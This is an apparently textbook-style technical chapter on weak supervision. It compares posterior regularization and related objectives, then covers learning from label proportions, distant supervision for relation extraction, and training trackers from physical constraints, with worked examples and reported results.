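Ganchev and colleagues also showed how their method relates to CODL and generalized expectation criteria. All three approximate a Bayesian approach, proposed by Liang, Jordan and Klein in 2009, that treats the developer's knowledge as a measurement. It assumes that somebody has measured the features of the true labeling, for example by counting its verbs, and reports the value $b$, possibly with an error. A noise model $p_N(b \mid \phi)$ gives the probability of reporting $b$ when the true value is $\phi$.

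Each method adds a different term to the log-likelihood. In the table, $p$ is the model's posterior.

| Method | Term for the constraints |
|---|---|
| Bayesian measurements | $\log \mathbb{E}_p[\, p_N(b \mid \phi(X, Y)) \,]$ |
| Generalized expectation | $\log p_N(b \mid \mathbb{E}_p[\phi(X, Y)])$ |
| Posterior regularization | $\max_q \{ \log p_N(b \mid \mathbb{E}_q[\phi(X, Y)]) - \mathrm{KL}(q \Vert p) \}$ |
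| CODL | $\max_Y \{ \log p_N(b \mid \phi(X, Y)) + \log p(Y \mid X) \}$ |

The Bayesian term averages the noise model over every labeling, which is intractable for almost all noise models. Generalized expectation moves the average inside the noise model, comparing the measurement with the average value of the features. This is exact if the posterior puts all its probability on one labeling.

Posterior regularization then uses a variational approximation, replacing the posterior in that comparison with a separate distribution $q$ and penalizing the distance between the two. Liang, Jordan and Klein also derived this objective from the Bayesian term, using a variational approximation and Jensen's inequality. CODL further restricts $q$ to the single highest-scoring labeling.

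Using a separate distribution $q$ makes training faster because it avoids the covariances in the gradient for generalized expectation. Computing them usually squares the running time for a sequence or tree model. Bellare, Druck and McCallum introduced $q$ for this reason in *Alternating Projections for Learning with Expectation Constraints*, and arrived at the version of posterior regularization that penalizes violations. The projections in the title are the two steps of training, which move $q$ toward the constraints and then the model toward $q$.

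"Dogs bark" illustrates the differences. Suppose the developer knows that the sentence has exactly one verb, and the model again starts with a probability of 0.2 that "dogs" is a verb and 0.3 that "bark" is. The two labelings that satisfy this constraint have probabilities of $0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.14$ if "dogs" is the verb and $0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.24$ if "bark" is. The Bayesian approach therefore gives "bark" a probability of $0.24 / 0.38$, or 0.63. Posterior regularization gives it 0.57, as before, because it constrains only the average. CODL with one labeling treats "bark" as certainly the verb. Generalized expectation changes the weights directly until the average number of verbs approaches 1, without computing corrected labels.

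The methods also differ in how they treat uncertain models. In the earlier example of 100 "puck" documents, a model that predicts hockey with probability 0.9 for every document incurs no penalty under generalized expectation or posterior regularization. If the developer knows that exactly 90 are about hockey, the Bayesian term penalizes this model because it gives only a 13% probability to there being exactly 90 hockey documents. None of the four objectives penalizes a model that is certain about every document but labels the wrong 90 as hockey.

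Ganchev and colleagues left open how much accuracy each approximation costs in practice.

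## Learning individual labels from group proportions

*Learning from label proportions* trains a classifier for individual examples using bags of unlabeled examples and the proportion of each class in every bag. Election results are a typical case, because a campaign can see how each district voted but not how each person voted. Knowing that 90 of the 100 documents in a bag are about hockey doesn't show which 90 they are, but comparing bags with different proportions can show what the members of each class look like.

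*Estimating Labels from Label Proportions* (Quadrianto, Smola and colleagues, 2009) gives other examples. A spam filter could learn from a bag of almost pure spam, collected at addresses set up as bait, and a user's inbox with an estimated share of spam. A shop may want to find the customers who buy only when they have a coupon. It has one bag of people who bought without a discount and another of people who bought during one, and the second bag mixes coupon-only customers with those who would have bought anyway.

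### From bag averages to class averages

The method of Quadrianto and colleagues is known as the mean map. Suppose every example has one numerical feature. In the first bag, 80% of the examples are positive and the feature averages 2.2. In the second, 30% are positive and it averages 0.2. Let $a$ be the feature's average among positive examples and $b$ its average among negative ones. If these are the same in both bags, then

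$$0.8a + 0.2b = 2.2, \qquad 0.3a + 0.7b = 0.2$$

The only solution is $a = 3$ and $b = -1$, which gives the class averages without any individual labels. The method solves the same equations for each feature, and it uses least squares when there are more bags than classes.

For a log-linear model, these averages are enough to train a classifier. Write the labels as $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and let $p(y \mid x) = \exp(y\,\theta \cdot x)/Z(x)$. The log-likelihood of $N$ labeled examples would be

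$$\theta \cdot \sum_i y_i x_i \; - \; \sum_i \log Z(x_i)$$

The labels occur only in the first sum. If a share $p$ of the examples is positive, the expected value of that sum is $N(pa - (1-p)b)$, which is $2N$ in the example when $p$ is one half. Training substitutes this value for the unknown sum. If $p$ is also unknown, the class averages help to estimate it. For instance, new examples with an average of 1.4 would be 60% positive, because $0.6 \times 3 + 0.4 \times (-1) = 1.4$.

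Quadrianto and colleagues prove that, up to constants, their estimates converge as fast as those from fully labeled data. The proof assumes that each class has the same distribution in every bag, which they call crucial. This could easily be false for voting data, for example if a party's rural supporters are older than its urban ones. If the positive examples in the second bag average 4 instead of 3, that bag's average rises to 0.5 and the equations give $a = 2.88$ and $b = -0.52$. The estimate for the negative class is then wrong even though that class did not change. With two classes, two bags with different proportions always give a solution, so the mistake could not be detected from the data. With more bags, the equations might fit poorly, which could reveal it.

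The two bags' proportions also have to differ. If both bags are 50% positive, the left side of both equations is $0.5a + 0.5b$, so there are infinitely many solutions if the bag averages are equal and none if they differ by chance. If the proportions are close, small errors in the averages can change the solution a lot. An error of 0.1 in the first bag's average changes $a$ by 2.55 when the proportions are 51% and 49%, but by only 0.14 when they are 80% and 30%.

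The experiments showed this effect too. On a three-class dataset of DNA sequences, the error rate was 14.8% when two of the three bags each contained a single class and 31.3% when every bag mixed all three classes. Always predicting the largest class gave an error rate of 41.6%.

### Matching the proportion in each bag

Another approach is to train a classifier until the class proportions it predicts in each bag match the known ones. This works with any model, including a neural network, and does not require a class to look the same in every bag. However, a classifier can match the proportions in every bag and still mislabel individual examples.

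As with the hockey documents, a classifier can predict the right number of positives but pick the wrong individuals. In a bag of 100 people, it can misclassify up to 40 if 80 are positive, and up to 60 if 30 are positive. Yu, Choromanski and colleagues (2014) point out in *On Learning from Label Proportions* that if every bag is 50% positive, a classifier can match every bag's proportion and misclassify everyone.

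They also prove that if at least a fraction $1 - \eta$ of a bag's members have the same label, and the predicted proportion is within $\epsilon$ of the true one, then at least a fraction $1 - 2\eta - \epsilon$ of the individual predictions are correct. For example, a classifier that exactly matches the proportion in a bag that is 95% positive is right about at least 90% of its members. The result holds however the bag was formed, but it guarantees almost nothing for a bag that is close to 50% positive.

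The trivial solution for overall class proportions can reappear within each bag. If the inputs include a postcode that identifies the district, a classifier can match both proportions by predicting 0.8 for everyone in one district and 0.3 for everyone in the other.

The same problem arises when a developer uses review scores to learn the sentiment of individual sentences, treating each score as a rough proportion of positive sentences. Giving every sentence its review's score satisfies the constraint perfectly. A sufficiency term can require similar sentences to have similar scores. A sentence such as "the food was great" then can't score high in a good review and low in a bad one, so the bad review's low score has to come from its other sentences.

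### Why large bags hide errors

Suppose a bag's members are drawn independently from one population, and the classifier predicts the right share of positives in that population. Its false positives and false negatives then cancel on average. If it misclassifies a share $\beta$ of individuals, its error on the proportion in a bag of $r$ members is typically about $\sqrt{\beta/r}$. For a classifier that is wrong about 20% of individuals, this error is 14 percentage points with bags of 10, 4.5 points with bags of 100 and 1.4 points with bags of 1,000. A small error on large bags is therefore weak evidence that the individual labels are right. In the analysis by Yu and colleagues, the individual error rate compatible with a given accuracy on proportions grows roughly linearly with bag size.

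Predicting the proportions themselves is much easier. Yu and colleagues show that the average proportion error on new bags is, with probability $1 - \delta$, at most $\epsilon$ above the error on the training bags if the number of training bags $m$ satisfies

$$m \ge \frac{64}{\epsilon^2}\left(2V \ln\frac{12r}{\epsilon} + \ln\frac{4}{\delta}\right)$$

Here $V$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the set of possible classifiers is. The only assumption is that the bags are drawn independently from one distribution over bags. The required number of bags grows logarithmically with bag size. With $V = 10$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, going from bags of 10 to bags of 1,000 raises it by only 63%. But to keep the individual error rate constant, $\epsilon$ has to shrink as the bags grow, which requires many more bags.

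A campaign may have official results for a whole district but data on only some of its voters, so the proportion in its sample differs from the official one. A random sample of 738 voters is enough to keep the difference within five percentage points with 95% probability, according to a standard bound that Yu and colleagues apply.

### An unbiased estimate of the loss

Busa-Fekete, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Easy Learning from Label Proportions*, aim directly at the individual error. They assume that every member of every bag is an independent draw from the same population, of which a share $p$ is positive. Consider one member, with label $y$ equal to 1 or 0, of a bag of size $k$. The other members include $(k-1)p$ positives on average, so the expected number of positives in the bag is $y + (k-1)p$. If the bag's actual proportion is $\alpha$, the quantity

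$$\tilde{y} = k\alpha - (k-1)p$$

is therefore equal to $y$ on average. Their method, EasyLLP, uses it as a stand-in for the missing label:

$$\tilde{y}\,\ell(f(x), 1) + (1 - \tilde{y})\,\ell(f(x), 0)$$

On average, this equals the true loss for any classifier $f$ and any loss function $\ell$. The average proportion over all bags estimates $p$.

The stand-in labels are very noisy because each depends on the labels of everyone else in the bag. The noise has variance $(k-1)p(1-p)$, so it grows with the bag size $k$ and is smaller when one class is rare. EasyLLP needs about $k$ times as many individuals as supervised learning to get a similar guarantee, or about one bag for every label a supervised learner would need.

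An unbiased loss can still be a bad one to minimize. Suppose $p$ is one half and a bag of ten has six positives. Then $\tilde{y} = 6 - 4.5 = 1.5$, and the loss for a negative label gets a weight of −0.5. With the usual log loss, a network can push the total toward minus infinity by predicting probabilities ever closer to one that each of the ten members is positive. A flexible network can do this separately for each bag it has memorized.

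This appears to happen in practice. *Rethinking Learning from Label Proportions via Moment Matching* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With random bags of 16 to 128 images, EasyLLP averaged 29.4% accuracy, compared with 79.7% for simple proportion matching. Taking the absolute value of the loss, to keep it from becoming negative, raised EasyLLP's accuracy to 45.9%. A method from *Optimal Learning from Label Proportions with General Loss Functions* (2025) also suffered from negative losses.

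Busa-Fekete and colleagues had reported much better results on two-class problems, where EasyLLP did about as well as the mean map with linear models. They also saw test accuracy fall during repeated passes over the same bags. They expected less of a drop on larger datasets when training uses each example only once.

### When matching is computationally hard

Finding a classifier that matches the proportions can be difficult in itself. *On the Complexity of Learning from Label Proportions* (2020) studies a learner that gets a single bag of independent examples and has to find a function that predicts the right share of positives. Although this is a weaker goal than labeling individuals, the paper proves that it is computationally hard for some kinds of function that are easy to learn from individual labels.

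Monotone disjunctions, rules of the form "positive if the patient has symptom A or symptom B or symptom C", are hard to learn from proportions. A learner with individual labels can start with all the symptoms and delete every one that occurs in a negative patient, but a proportion doesn't show which patients are negative. Parities, which are positive if an odd number of certain features are present, are also hard. The learner lacks the linear equation that each individual label would supply about which features count.

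These are worst-case results, so they do not rule out success on ordinary data. The paper also gives a positive result for linear classifiers over yes-or-no features, provided that every combination of features is equally likely, which is rarely true of real data.

### Predicting income from census groups

Yu and colleagues tested the idea on 1994 census data for 32,561 people, with 123 yes-or-no attributes such as occupation and marital status. The task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They divided the training data into bags by one attribute at a time, and the only income information they gave the program was the share of high earners in each bag. The program, from *∝SVM for learning with label proportions* (2013), searches for a linear classifier and the missing labels together. The baseline assigns each person the majority label of their bag.

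| Bags formed by | Number of bags | Error of the classifier | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native country | 41 | 18.8% | 24.0% |
| Education | 16 | 19.6% | 22.3% |
| Occupation | 15 | 18.2% | 24.3% |
| Family relationship | 5 | 18.6% | 24.2% |
| Race | 5 | 24.0% | 24.3% |

Fifteen proportions were thus enough to remove a quarter of the baseline's errors. The choice of groups mattered more than their number. Dividing people into five groups by family relationship worked well, but dividing them into five by race hardly helped. Yu and colleagues explain that the racial groups had similar distributions of attributes, which made most of those bags redundant. They tuned the program on the proportions of held-out bags, so no individual labels influenced the classifier.

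### Bags that are not random

Much of the theory assumes that bags are formed at random, but voters in one region or patients at one hospital tend to resemble each other. Ma and colleagues allow the grouping to depend on the inputs. They assume only that, given the inputs, each person's label depends on that person's input and not on the other labels.

Their method extends proportion matching from individuals to pairs, triples and larger sets. Suppose a bag of four has two positives. Of the 12 ordered pairs of different members, 2 consist of two positives, a share of 1/6. A classifier that predicts 0.5 for everyone matches the proportion, but it implies a share of ¼ for such pairs, so the pair constraint penalizes it. A classifier that is certain of two positives and two negatives matches both. (If the labels really are as unpredictable as coin tosses, the observed share of positive pairs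 averages ¼ over many bags, so training would still favor the uncertain classifier.)

Ma and colleagues prove that each added order of matching can only shrink the set of best solutions and never excludes the right classifier, if the model can represent it. They do not prove that the right classifier is the only solution left. In the bag of four, for example, any two members could be the positives without changing the share of pairs. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for four bag sizes.

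| Bags | Method | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Proportions only | 93.5 | 90.1 | 75.2 | 60.0 |
| Random | Pairs and larger sets | 94.0 | 92.0 | 84.1 | 66.7 |
| Similar images together | Proportions only | 93.3 | 91.3 | 86.3 | 72.9 |
| Similar images together | Pairs and larger sets | 94.0 | 92.3 | 89.1 | 75.2 |

Accuracy fell only a little with small bags but a lot with large ones, partly because the same images form fewer large bags. At the larger sizes, both methods did better when similar images shared a bag. Such bags are probably purer, which would fit the guarantee by Yu and colleagues. With 100 classes and random bags of 128, the new method's accuracy was only 23.8%.

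In a more realistic test, the bags were blood cells grouped by patient, and the task was to recognize 13 types of cell. Proportion matching reached 77.4% accuracy but a macro-averaged F1 of only 29.1%, so it did badly on many types. The new method reached 93.9% and 69.8%. However, the researchers chose the checkpoint from each training run that had the highest F1 on the gold test labels. A hospital with only proportions could not do this and might get worse results.

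### Advertising data and privacy

Online advertising has renewed interest in these methods. Advertisers want to predict which ad displays will lead to a conversion, such as a purchase. In 2023, Busa-Fekete and colleagues at Google described how Apple's reporting system SKAN gave advertising companies only aggregate conversion data, to obscure what individuals did. Google had proposed a similar system for Chrome and Android. In 2026, Ma and colleagues still listed privacy-sensitive measurement among the main applications. They noted that advertising platforms often group people by preset categories, which violates EasyLLP's assumption that bags are random.

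A method that recovers individual labels from aggregates also weakens the privacy that aggregation was meant to provide. Quadrianto and colleagues drew this conclusion from their own result and warned that some ways of anonymizing demographic data may not be safe. They mention a study that measured drug residues in city sewage. Someone might combine such measurements with detailed demographic data to estimate how likely particular people are to take drugs.

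The census experiment indicates the size of this risk. The classifier learned how attributes relate to income but was still wrong about nearly one person in five. Aggregates can reveal much more about a particular person if bags overlap, even without a classifier. If one report counts ten buyers among 50 people and another counts nine among the same people without Anna, then Anna must be a buyer.

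Yu and colleagues suggest that the cases where learning fails could help protect sensitive labels. For example, an organization could release only bags with proportions close to 50%, although an advertiser could not learn much from those bags either.

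## Extracting relations by matching text to a database: distant supervision

*Distant supervision* trains a program to find facts in text, using a database of known facts in place of labeled sentences. If a database lists Marshfield as the birthplace of the astronomer Edwin Hubble, a sentence that mentions both names may well state that he was born there. Like the proportion for a bag, the database entry gives information about a group of sentences without showing which of them state the fact.

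In *relation extraction*, a program decides whether a text states a certain relation, such as birthplace or nationality, between two entities, such as a person and a place. Hoffmann, Zhang and colleagues (2011), in *Knowledge-Based Weak Supervision for Information Extraction of Overlapping Relations*, credit the idea of using a database to Craven and Kumlien, who in 1999 matched a database of yeast proteins to abstracts of biomedical papers. Mintz, Bills and colleagues (2009), in *Distant supervision for relation extraction without labeled data*, applied the idea on a much larger scale. They used Freebase, a public database that took much of its content from tables in Wikipedia, and kept 1.8 million facts about 102 relations.

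### From a database entry to a classifier

Mintz and colleagues assume that a sentence naming two related entities is likely to express their relation. Suppose the text contains the sentences "Astronomer Edwin Hubble was born in Marshfield, Missouri" and "A statue of Edwin Hubble stands in Marshfield". The program handles them as follows:

1. A tagger marks "Edwin Hubble" as a person and "Marshfield" as a location.
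2. The program finds the pair in Freebase under "place of birth" and treats both sentences as evidence for that relation.
3. It converts each sentence into features, such as "person – was born in – location" and "person – stands in – location". Some features also include neighboring words, and others use the grammatical path between the two names.
4. It pools the features from all the pair's sentences into one training example with the label "place of birth".
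5. It trains a log-linear classifier on these examples and on randomly chosen pairs that Freebase does not list, which get the label "unrelated".

The label is wrong for the statue sentence, but this does little harm. "Was born in" occurs with many pairs of people and birthplaces and "stands in" with few, so the classifier gives "stands in" much less weight. Wrong matches do more harm when the same misleading phrase keeps occurring with the same relation.

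The program also combines evidence from several sentences when it looks for new facts. One sentence may call *Saving Private Ryan* "Steven Spielberg's film", which could mean that he wrote or produced it. Another may say that he "directed" it without saying that it is a film, so it could be a company. Together, the two sentences are good evidence that he was the film's director.

Mintz and colleagues trained the classifier on 800,000 Wikipedia articles and applied it to 400,000 others. They report that 67.6% of 10,000 extracted facts not in Freebase were correct. This precision varied widely between relations. Among the 1,000 highest-ranked facts for each relation, it was 91% for birthplaces, 46% for film directors and 42% for county seats. People judged samples of the output for only the ten most frequent relations, so these figures are weak evidence of precision on the other 92.

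### How often a match is wrong

Riedel, Yao and McCallum (2010), in *Modeling Relations and Their Mentions without Labeled Text*, stated the assumption in its strict form, that *every* sentence naming two related entities expresses their relation. To test it, they matched Freebase to Wikipedia and to the *New York Times*, and checked 100 matches from each source for each of three relations. Hoffmann and colleagues later checked matches in the same newspaper. The table gives the percentage of matched sentences that did not express the relation.

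| Relation | Wikipedia, Riedel and colleagues | News, Riedel and colleagues | News, Hoffmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 20% | 38% | 59% |
| Place of birth | 20% | 35% | 88% |
| Location contains location | 10% | 20% | 49% |

News reports often mention a person and a country together because of an event there, without stating that the person is a citizen. Riedel and colleagues put the average rate of wrong matches in news text at 31%, while Hoffmann and colleagues put it at 65%. The two groups may have used different standards for what counts as expressing a relation, so the widely cited 31% is uncertain and could be much too low.

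Some of the errors are systematic. Freebase lists Roger McNamee as a founder of the investment firm Elevation Partners, and one article calls him "a managing director at" the firm. Founders are often directors too, so a classifier trained on such matches learns to treat "director" as evidence that someone founded a company, and it then mislabels some directors as founders.

### At least one sentence

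The strict assumption is not even a necessary constraint, because a program that recognizes the statue sentence as irrelevant violates it. Riedel and colleagues therefore required only that, if the database lists a relation between two entities, *at least one* sentence express it.

Their model has a variable $y$ for the relation between two entities and a latent variable $z_i$ for each sentence that names both. If sentence $i$ expresses the relation, $z_i$ is 1, and otherwise it is 0. Features of a sentence count as evidence for the relation only if its $z_i$ is 1. During training, the database supplies the correct value of $y$, and a score for the latent variables expresses the constraint:

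$$F(z) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the pair is in the database and some } z_i = 1 \\ -1 & \text{if the pair is in the database and every } z_i = 0 \\ -\sum_i z_i & \text{if the pair is not in the database} \end{cases}$$

The training algorithm repeatedly changes a few variables and compares the old and new versions. If the model assigns a higher probability to the version with the lower total score, the algorithm adjusts the weights.

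For a listed pair with three sentences, the constraint gives seven of the eight possible assignments the same highest score. In the Hubble example, the score is the same whether the model selects the birth sentence, the statue sentence or both. The model has to choose among these options using what it has learned from other pairs. Because it uses the same weights for every pair, a phrase that fits many birthplaces has an advantage over one that fits only a few.

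Riedel and colleagues trained the model on *New York Times* articles from 2005 and 2006 and tested it on articles from 2007. Two annotators checked the 1,000 highest-ranked facts. Precision was 91% with the weaker constraint and 87% with the strict assumption, a 31% reduction in errors. For company founders, precision among the top 100 facts rose from 45% to 72%.

A third version had the same latent variables but encouraged the model to set them all to 1 for listed pairs. In the annotators' check, it did much worse than the simpler classifier with the strict assumption. The improvement therefore came from weakening the constraint, and adding latent variables without weakening it did not help.

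However, the two assumptions are equivalent for a pair with only one sentence. Surdeanu, Tibshirani and colleagues (2012), in *Multi-instance Multi-label Learning for Relation Extraction*, report that only 46.4% of the related pairs in this training data had more than one sentence, so the weaker constraint had no direct benefit for more than half of them.

The weaker constraint, that at least one sentence expresses the relation, can also be false. If 31% of matches are wrong and errors are independent, all three matches for a pair will be wrong about 3% of the time. But errors are probably not independent, since newspapers rarely state some kinds of fact. Hoffmann and colleagues examined matches for a relation between countries and their administrative divisions and found that only 0.2% of the sentences expressed it. The constraint was false for nearly all of these pairs, and their program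 learned nothing useful about the relation.

Entity types provide a further constraint. For example, a birthplace must be a location. Yao, Riedel and McCallum use such constraints to identify entity types and relations together in *Collective Cross-Document Relation Extraction Without Labelled Data*.

### Several relations for one pair

Riedel's model allows only one relation per pair of entities, but some pairs have several. Steve Jobs, for example, was both a founder and the CEO of Apple. Hoffmann and colleagues found that 18.3% of the Freebase facts that matched sentences in the 2007 articles concerned a pair with more than one relation.

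The MultiR model has a separate yes-or-no variable for each relation a pair might have. Each sentence has a latent variable whose value is either one of the relations or "none". A relation holds for the pair exactly when at least one sentence's variable has that relation as its value.

During training, MultiR first chooses the most probable label for each sentence without using the database. If the resulting facts differ from those in the database, it searches for the most probable labels that reproduce the listed facts. Suppose Freebase lists Jobs as founder and CEO. Each sentence about him gets one label, at least one sentence must be labeled "founder" and at least one "CEO", and no sentence may be labeled with an unlisted relation. MultiR then moves its weights toward these labels and away from the ones it first chose. The search is approximate but fast, and training took about one minute,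 compared with six hours for a reimplementation of Riedel's model.

Hoffmann and colleagues checked MultiR's predictions for individual sentences against human labels. MultiR reached 72.4% precision and 51.9% recall (the share of correct relations it found), for an F1 score of 60.5%. F1 fell to 40.3% when they instead made a separate training example for each fact about a pair, which produced contradictory examples.

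MultiR could also learn from matches that were mostly wrong. Only 12% of the sentences matched to birthplaces expressed the relation, yet all the birthplace extractions in the sample that the researchers checked were correct. But MultiR found only about a third of the sentences that stated a birthplace.

When two relations overlap, the database constraints may not distinguish them. If everyone had died in the town where they were born, swapping "place of birth" and "place of death" would still satisfy every constraint, and the program could not learn which sentences expressed which relation. People who died elsewhere break this symmetry. The relation for administrative divisions had few such distinguishing examples, because almost all of its matches also belonged to "contains".

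Surdeanu and colleagues replaced MultiR's fixed "at least one" rule with classifiers that can learn how relations interact. In their model, MIML-RE, a sentence classifier gives each sentence a latent label. A separate classifier for each relation then uses the labels of all sentences mentioning an entity pair to decide whether the relation holds. For example, the model can learn that one location can't both contain another and lie inside it.

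Training uses hard EM. The E-step goes through a pair's sentences and chooses each label to maximize

$$p(z_i \mid x_i) \prod_r p(y_r \mid z_1, \dots, z_m)$$

where $y_r$ is 1 if the database lists relation $r$ for the pair and 0 otherwise, and the other $m - 1$ labels keep their current values. The first factor favors labels that fit the sentence, and the product favors labels that lead to the listed relations. The M-step retrains both kinds of classifier on the result.

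Suppose the database lists Barack Obama as born in the United States and employed by it. A sentence about his birth should be labeled "born in", and one that calls him president should be labeled "employed by". A sentence about his Senate campaign should get neither label.

As in earlier uses of EM, the results depended on the initial labels. Surdeanu and colleagues started with labels from a classifier trained under the strict assumption, which worked better than random labels. They also split the pairs into groups and labeled each group with a classifier trained on the others, so that no classifier labeled its own training sentences.

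MIML-RE improved modestly on a strong version of the strict method, which still assumed that every match was correct but treated sentences separately and allowed several relations per pair. Its best F1 score was about one point higher on the news data and three points higher on a second dataset. For pairs with at least ten sentences, which gave the model the most evidence for inferring the latent labels, the scores were as follows.

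| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiR | 48.6 | 29.8 | 37.0 |
| Improved strict method | 43.8 | 36.8 | 40.0 |
| MIML-RE with only the "at least one" feature | 56.1 | 32.5 | 41.1 |
| MIML-RE | 64.8 | 31.6 | 42.6 |

Later neural systems also tried to reduce the effect of wrong matches. *Looking Beyond Label Noise* (2019) mentions selective attention, which lets a network give more weight to some of the sentences that mention an entity pair than to others. Developers can also combine a database with other noisy sources and estimate each source's accuracy from how often the sources agree.

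### Facts missing from the database

The "at least one" constraint corrects for sentences wrongly matched to a listed fact, but databases also omit many true facts. All the methods above use unlisted pairs as negative examples. Riedel's score, for instance, penalizes the model for every sentence it selects for an unlisted pair, even if the sentence plainly states the relation.

Mintz and colleagues recognized the problem but expected such false negatives to have little effect on training. They also used the database for evaluation, by hiding half of its facts during training and checking how many of the program's extractions were among the hidden facts. This takes little effort, but it counts every true fact missing from the database as an error. If a program extracts 100 facts, of which 90 are true and 50 are in the database, its measured precision is 50% instead of 90%.

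Hoffmann and colleagues checked MultiR's ten most confident "errors" and found that all ten were true facts missing from Freebase. Riedel and colleagues also measured much higher precision with human judges than with the database, although the two tests used different entity pairs.

Surdeanu and colleagues describe an alternative, which treats a pair as a negative example only if the database lists a different value for the same entity and relation. If the database lists Marshfield as Hubble's birthplace, the pair of Hubble and Chicago becomes a negative example for that relation. This works for birthplaces because each person has only one, but it can fail for relations with several correct values.

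*Revisiting DocRED* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes such a case, Taylor Swift's song "I Knew You Were Trouble". The Wikipedia article names two producers, Max Martin and Shellback, but Shellback was missing from both the database Wikidata and DocRED, a standard dataset for extracting relations from whole documents. Under the rule above, the entry for Max Martin would make Shellback a negative example.

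### What happened when people added the missing facts

Human annotators checked DocRED's labels, but which facts they checked depended on distant supervision. An average document has about 394 entity pairs and 96 possible relations, or roughly 38,000 candidate facts, which is too many to check by hand. Annotators therefore saw only about 20 suggestions per document from matching Wikidata and 8 from a trained model, and kept 12.5 on average. They could remove false matches but couldn't add facts that neither source had suggested.

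Tan and colleagues used three newer models to generate further candidate facts for 4,053 of the documents. Two annotators checked each candidate, and a third settled disagreements. The new version, Re-DocRED, contains 120,664 facts, up from 50,503, so the original labels had omitted more than half of the facts.

Models trained and tested on Re-DocRED scored about 13 F1 points higher than models trained and tested on DocRED. Because both the training and the test labels changed, the difference does not show how much the models themselves improved.

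In a related experiment, Tan and colleagues used Re-TACRED, a corrected dataset of single sentences. They changed 30% of its positive labels to "no relation" in both the training and test data, and F1 fell from 90.9% to 68.5%. Some of this drop comes from the altered test labels, because even a perfect program would have only 70% precision on them, which with 100% recall gives an F1 score of 82%. When the program only had to identify which relation a related pair had, its score hardly changed (96.8% before and 96.5% after). The missing labels therefore mainly affected how well it detected whether a pair was related at all.

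DocRED's development set had 12.3 facts per document before the revision and about 34.8 afterwards. If the revised labels are correct and complete, the same arithmetic gives a perfect program a precision of only 35% on the original labels and an F1 score of about 52%. But a model that Tan and colleagues trained on the original data had an F1 score of 64.1%. It could beat a perfect program on this test only by leaving out many true facts that the annotators had also left out. Optimizing for this score therefore trains a model to reproduce the gaps in the database.

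Re-DocRED may still have gaps, since annotators again checked only what models suggested. Another group avoided this by having two experts annotate 96 documents from scratch. But Tan and colleagues report that their own evaluation documents contain more facts on average than those 96, so people reading without suggestions also miss many. The revised training documents average 28.1 facts, compared with 34.9 in the test documents, although both have about the same number of entities, so the training data probably still contain many false negatives.

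## Training trackers and depth estimators from physics and geometry

A law of physics applies to every falling object in every video, whereas a database of facts has gaps. Stewart and Ermon used such laws to train neural networks that locate objects in images. Gravity alone was enough to train a network that tracks a thrown pillow. The networks that locate a walking man and video game characters needed sufficiency terms as well.

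### A thrown pillow

The network receives one image of a pillow in flight and outputs one number, the pillow's height. Under gravity, the heights in successive frames lie on a parabola with a fixed curvature:

$$y_i = y_0 + v_0\,(i\Delta t) + a\,(i\Delta t)^2$$

Here $\Delta t$ is the 0.1 seconds between frames and $a$ is −9.8 m/s². The starting height $y_0$ and velocity $v_0$ differ from throw to throw, so the constraint leaves them free. Training computes the loss for five consecutive frames as follows:

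1. Run the network on each frame separately to get five heights.
2. Subtract the gravity term $a(i\Delta t)^2$ from each height.
3. Fit a straight line to the results by least squares. If the heights were right, the line fits perfectly.
4. Add the gravity terms back to the line, which gives a parabola with the required curvature.
5. Add up the absolute differences between this parabola and the network's heights.

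In matrix form, let $\mathbf{a}$ contain the five gravity terms and let row $i$ of $A$ be $(i\Delta t, 1)$. The parabola and the loss are then

$$\hat{y} = \mathbf{a} + A(A^TA)^{-1}A^T(f(x) - \mathbf{a}), \qquad g = \sum_i |\hat{y}_i - f(x)_i|$$

A constant output fails this test because subtracting the gravity terms from it leaves a curve, $0.098\,i^2$ plus a constant, which no straight line can fit. The best line through 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 misses them by 2, −1, −2, −1 and 2, so the loss is $8 \times 0.098 \approx 0.78$. Without gravity, the loss of a constant output would be zero. Gravity also fixes the scale and direction of the heights. If the network outputs $\lambda$ times the right height, the loss is $0.78 \times |1 - \lambda|$, so an upside-down output ($\lambda = -1$) has a higher loss than a constant one.

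(The equation as printed has $a$ where physics has $a/2$. With the right coefficient, a constant output costs 0.39. Training with the printed equation would make all heights twice as large, but this does not change their correlation with the true heights.)

The network must also process one frame at a time, because with access to all five frames it could output the same parabola for every throw and have zero loss. When it receives a single frame, from a window that starts at a random point in the throw, it has to use the pillow's position in the image to determine which point of the parabola to output.

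Stewart and Ermon report that training recovered the height up to an additive constant, since the constraint doesn't determine where zero is. The constraint also allows any multiple of the pillow's horizontal position to be added to the output. Because the pillow moves sideways at a nearly constant speed, this addition changes only the straight line in step 3, and the loss would still be zero. The choice of network and the training procedure have to prevent such outputs.

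The researchers filmed 65 pillow throws with a laptop webcam, 602 images in total, and kept 25 throws for evaluation. The network's predicted heights had a correlation of 90.1% with hand-measured heights in pixels, compared with 94.5% for a supervised network and an expected 12.1% for random output. The supervised network had a slightly easier task because it predicted heights in pixels and did not have to allow for the pillow's distance from the camera.

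### A man walking at constant speed

The second network had to find the horizontal position of a man walking past the camera. He walked at a roughly constant speed, so his positions in successive frames should lie on a straight line when plotted against time. The loss is the same as before but without the gravity term, which had ruled out constant outputs. If the positions $y_i$ lie on a line, so do $\lambda y_i + C$ for any $\lambda$ and $C$, including $\lambda = 0$, which makes every output the same.

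Stewart and Ermon added two sufficiency terms. One rewards a higher standard deviation across the five outputs, with a weight of 0.6. On its own, this term would reward the network for making $\lambda$ infinitely large, so the other term penalizes outputs below 0 or above 10, with a weight of 0.8. The best evenly spaced outputs are then 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10, with a standard deviation of 3.54. Moving the last output to 11 and spacing the others evenly would increase the reward by only 0.21 and add a penalty of 0.8.

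These terms don't distinguish left from right, because subtracting every output from 10 leaves the loss unchanged. The evaluation didn't test for this either, because the researchers rescaled the outputs for each trajectory to fit the true positions as well as possible, which could include reversing their direction. The network could therefore have used a different scale or the opposite direction in each scene without lowering its score. The rescaling also makes high correlations easier to reach, and random noise averaged a correlation of 45% over five predictions.

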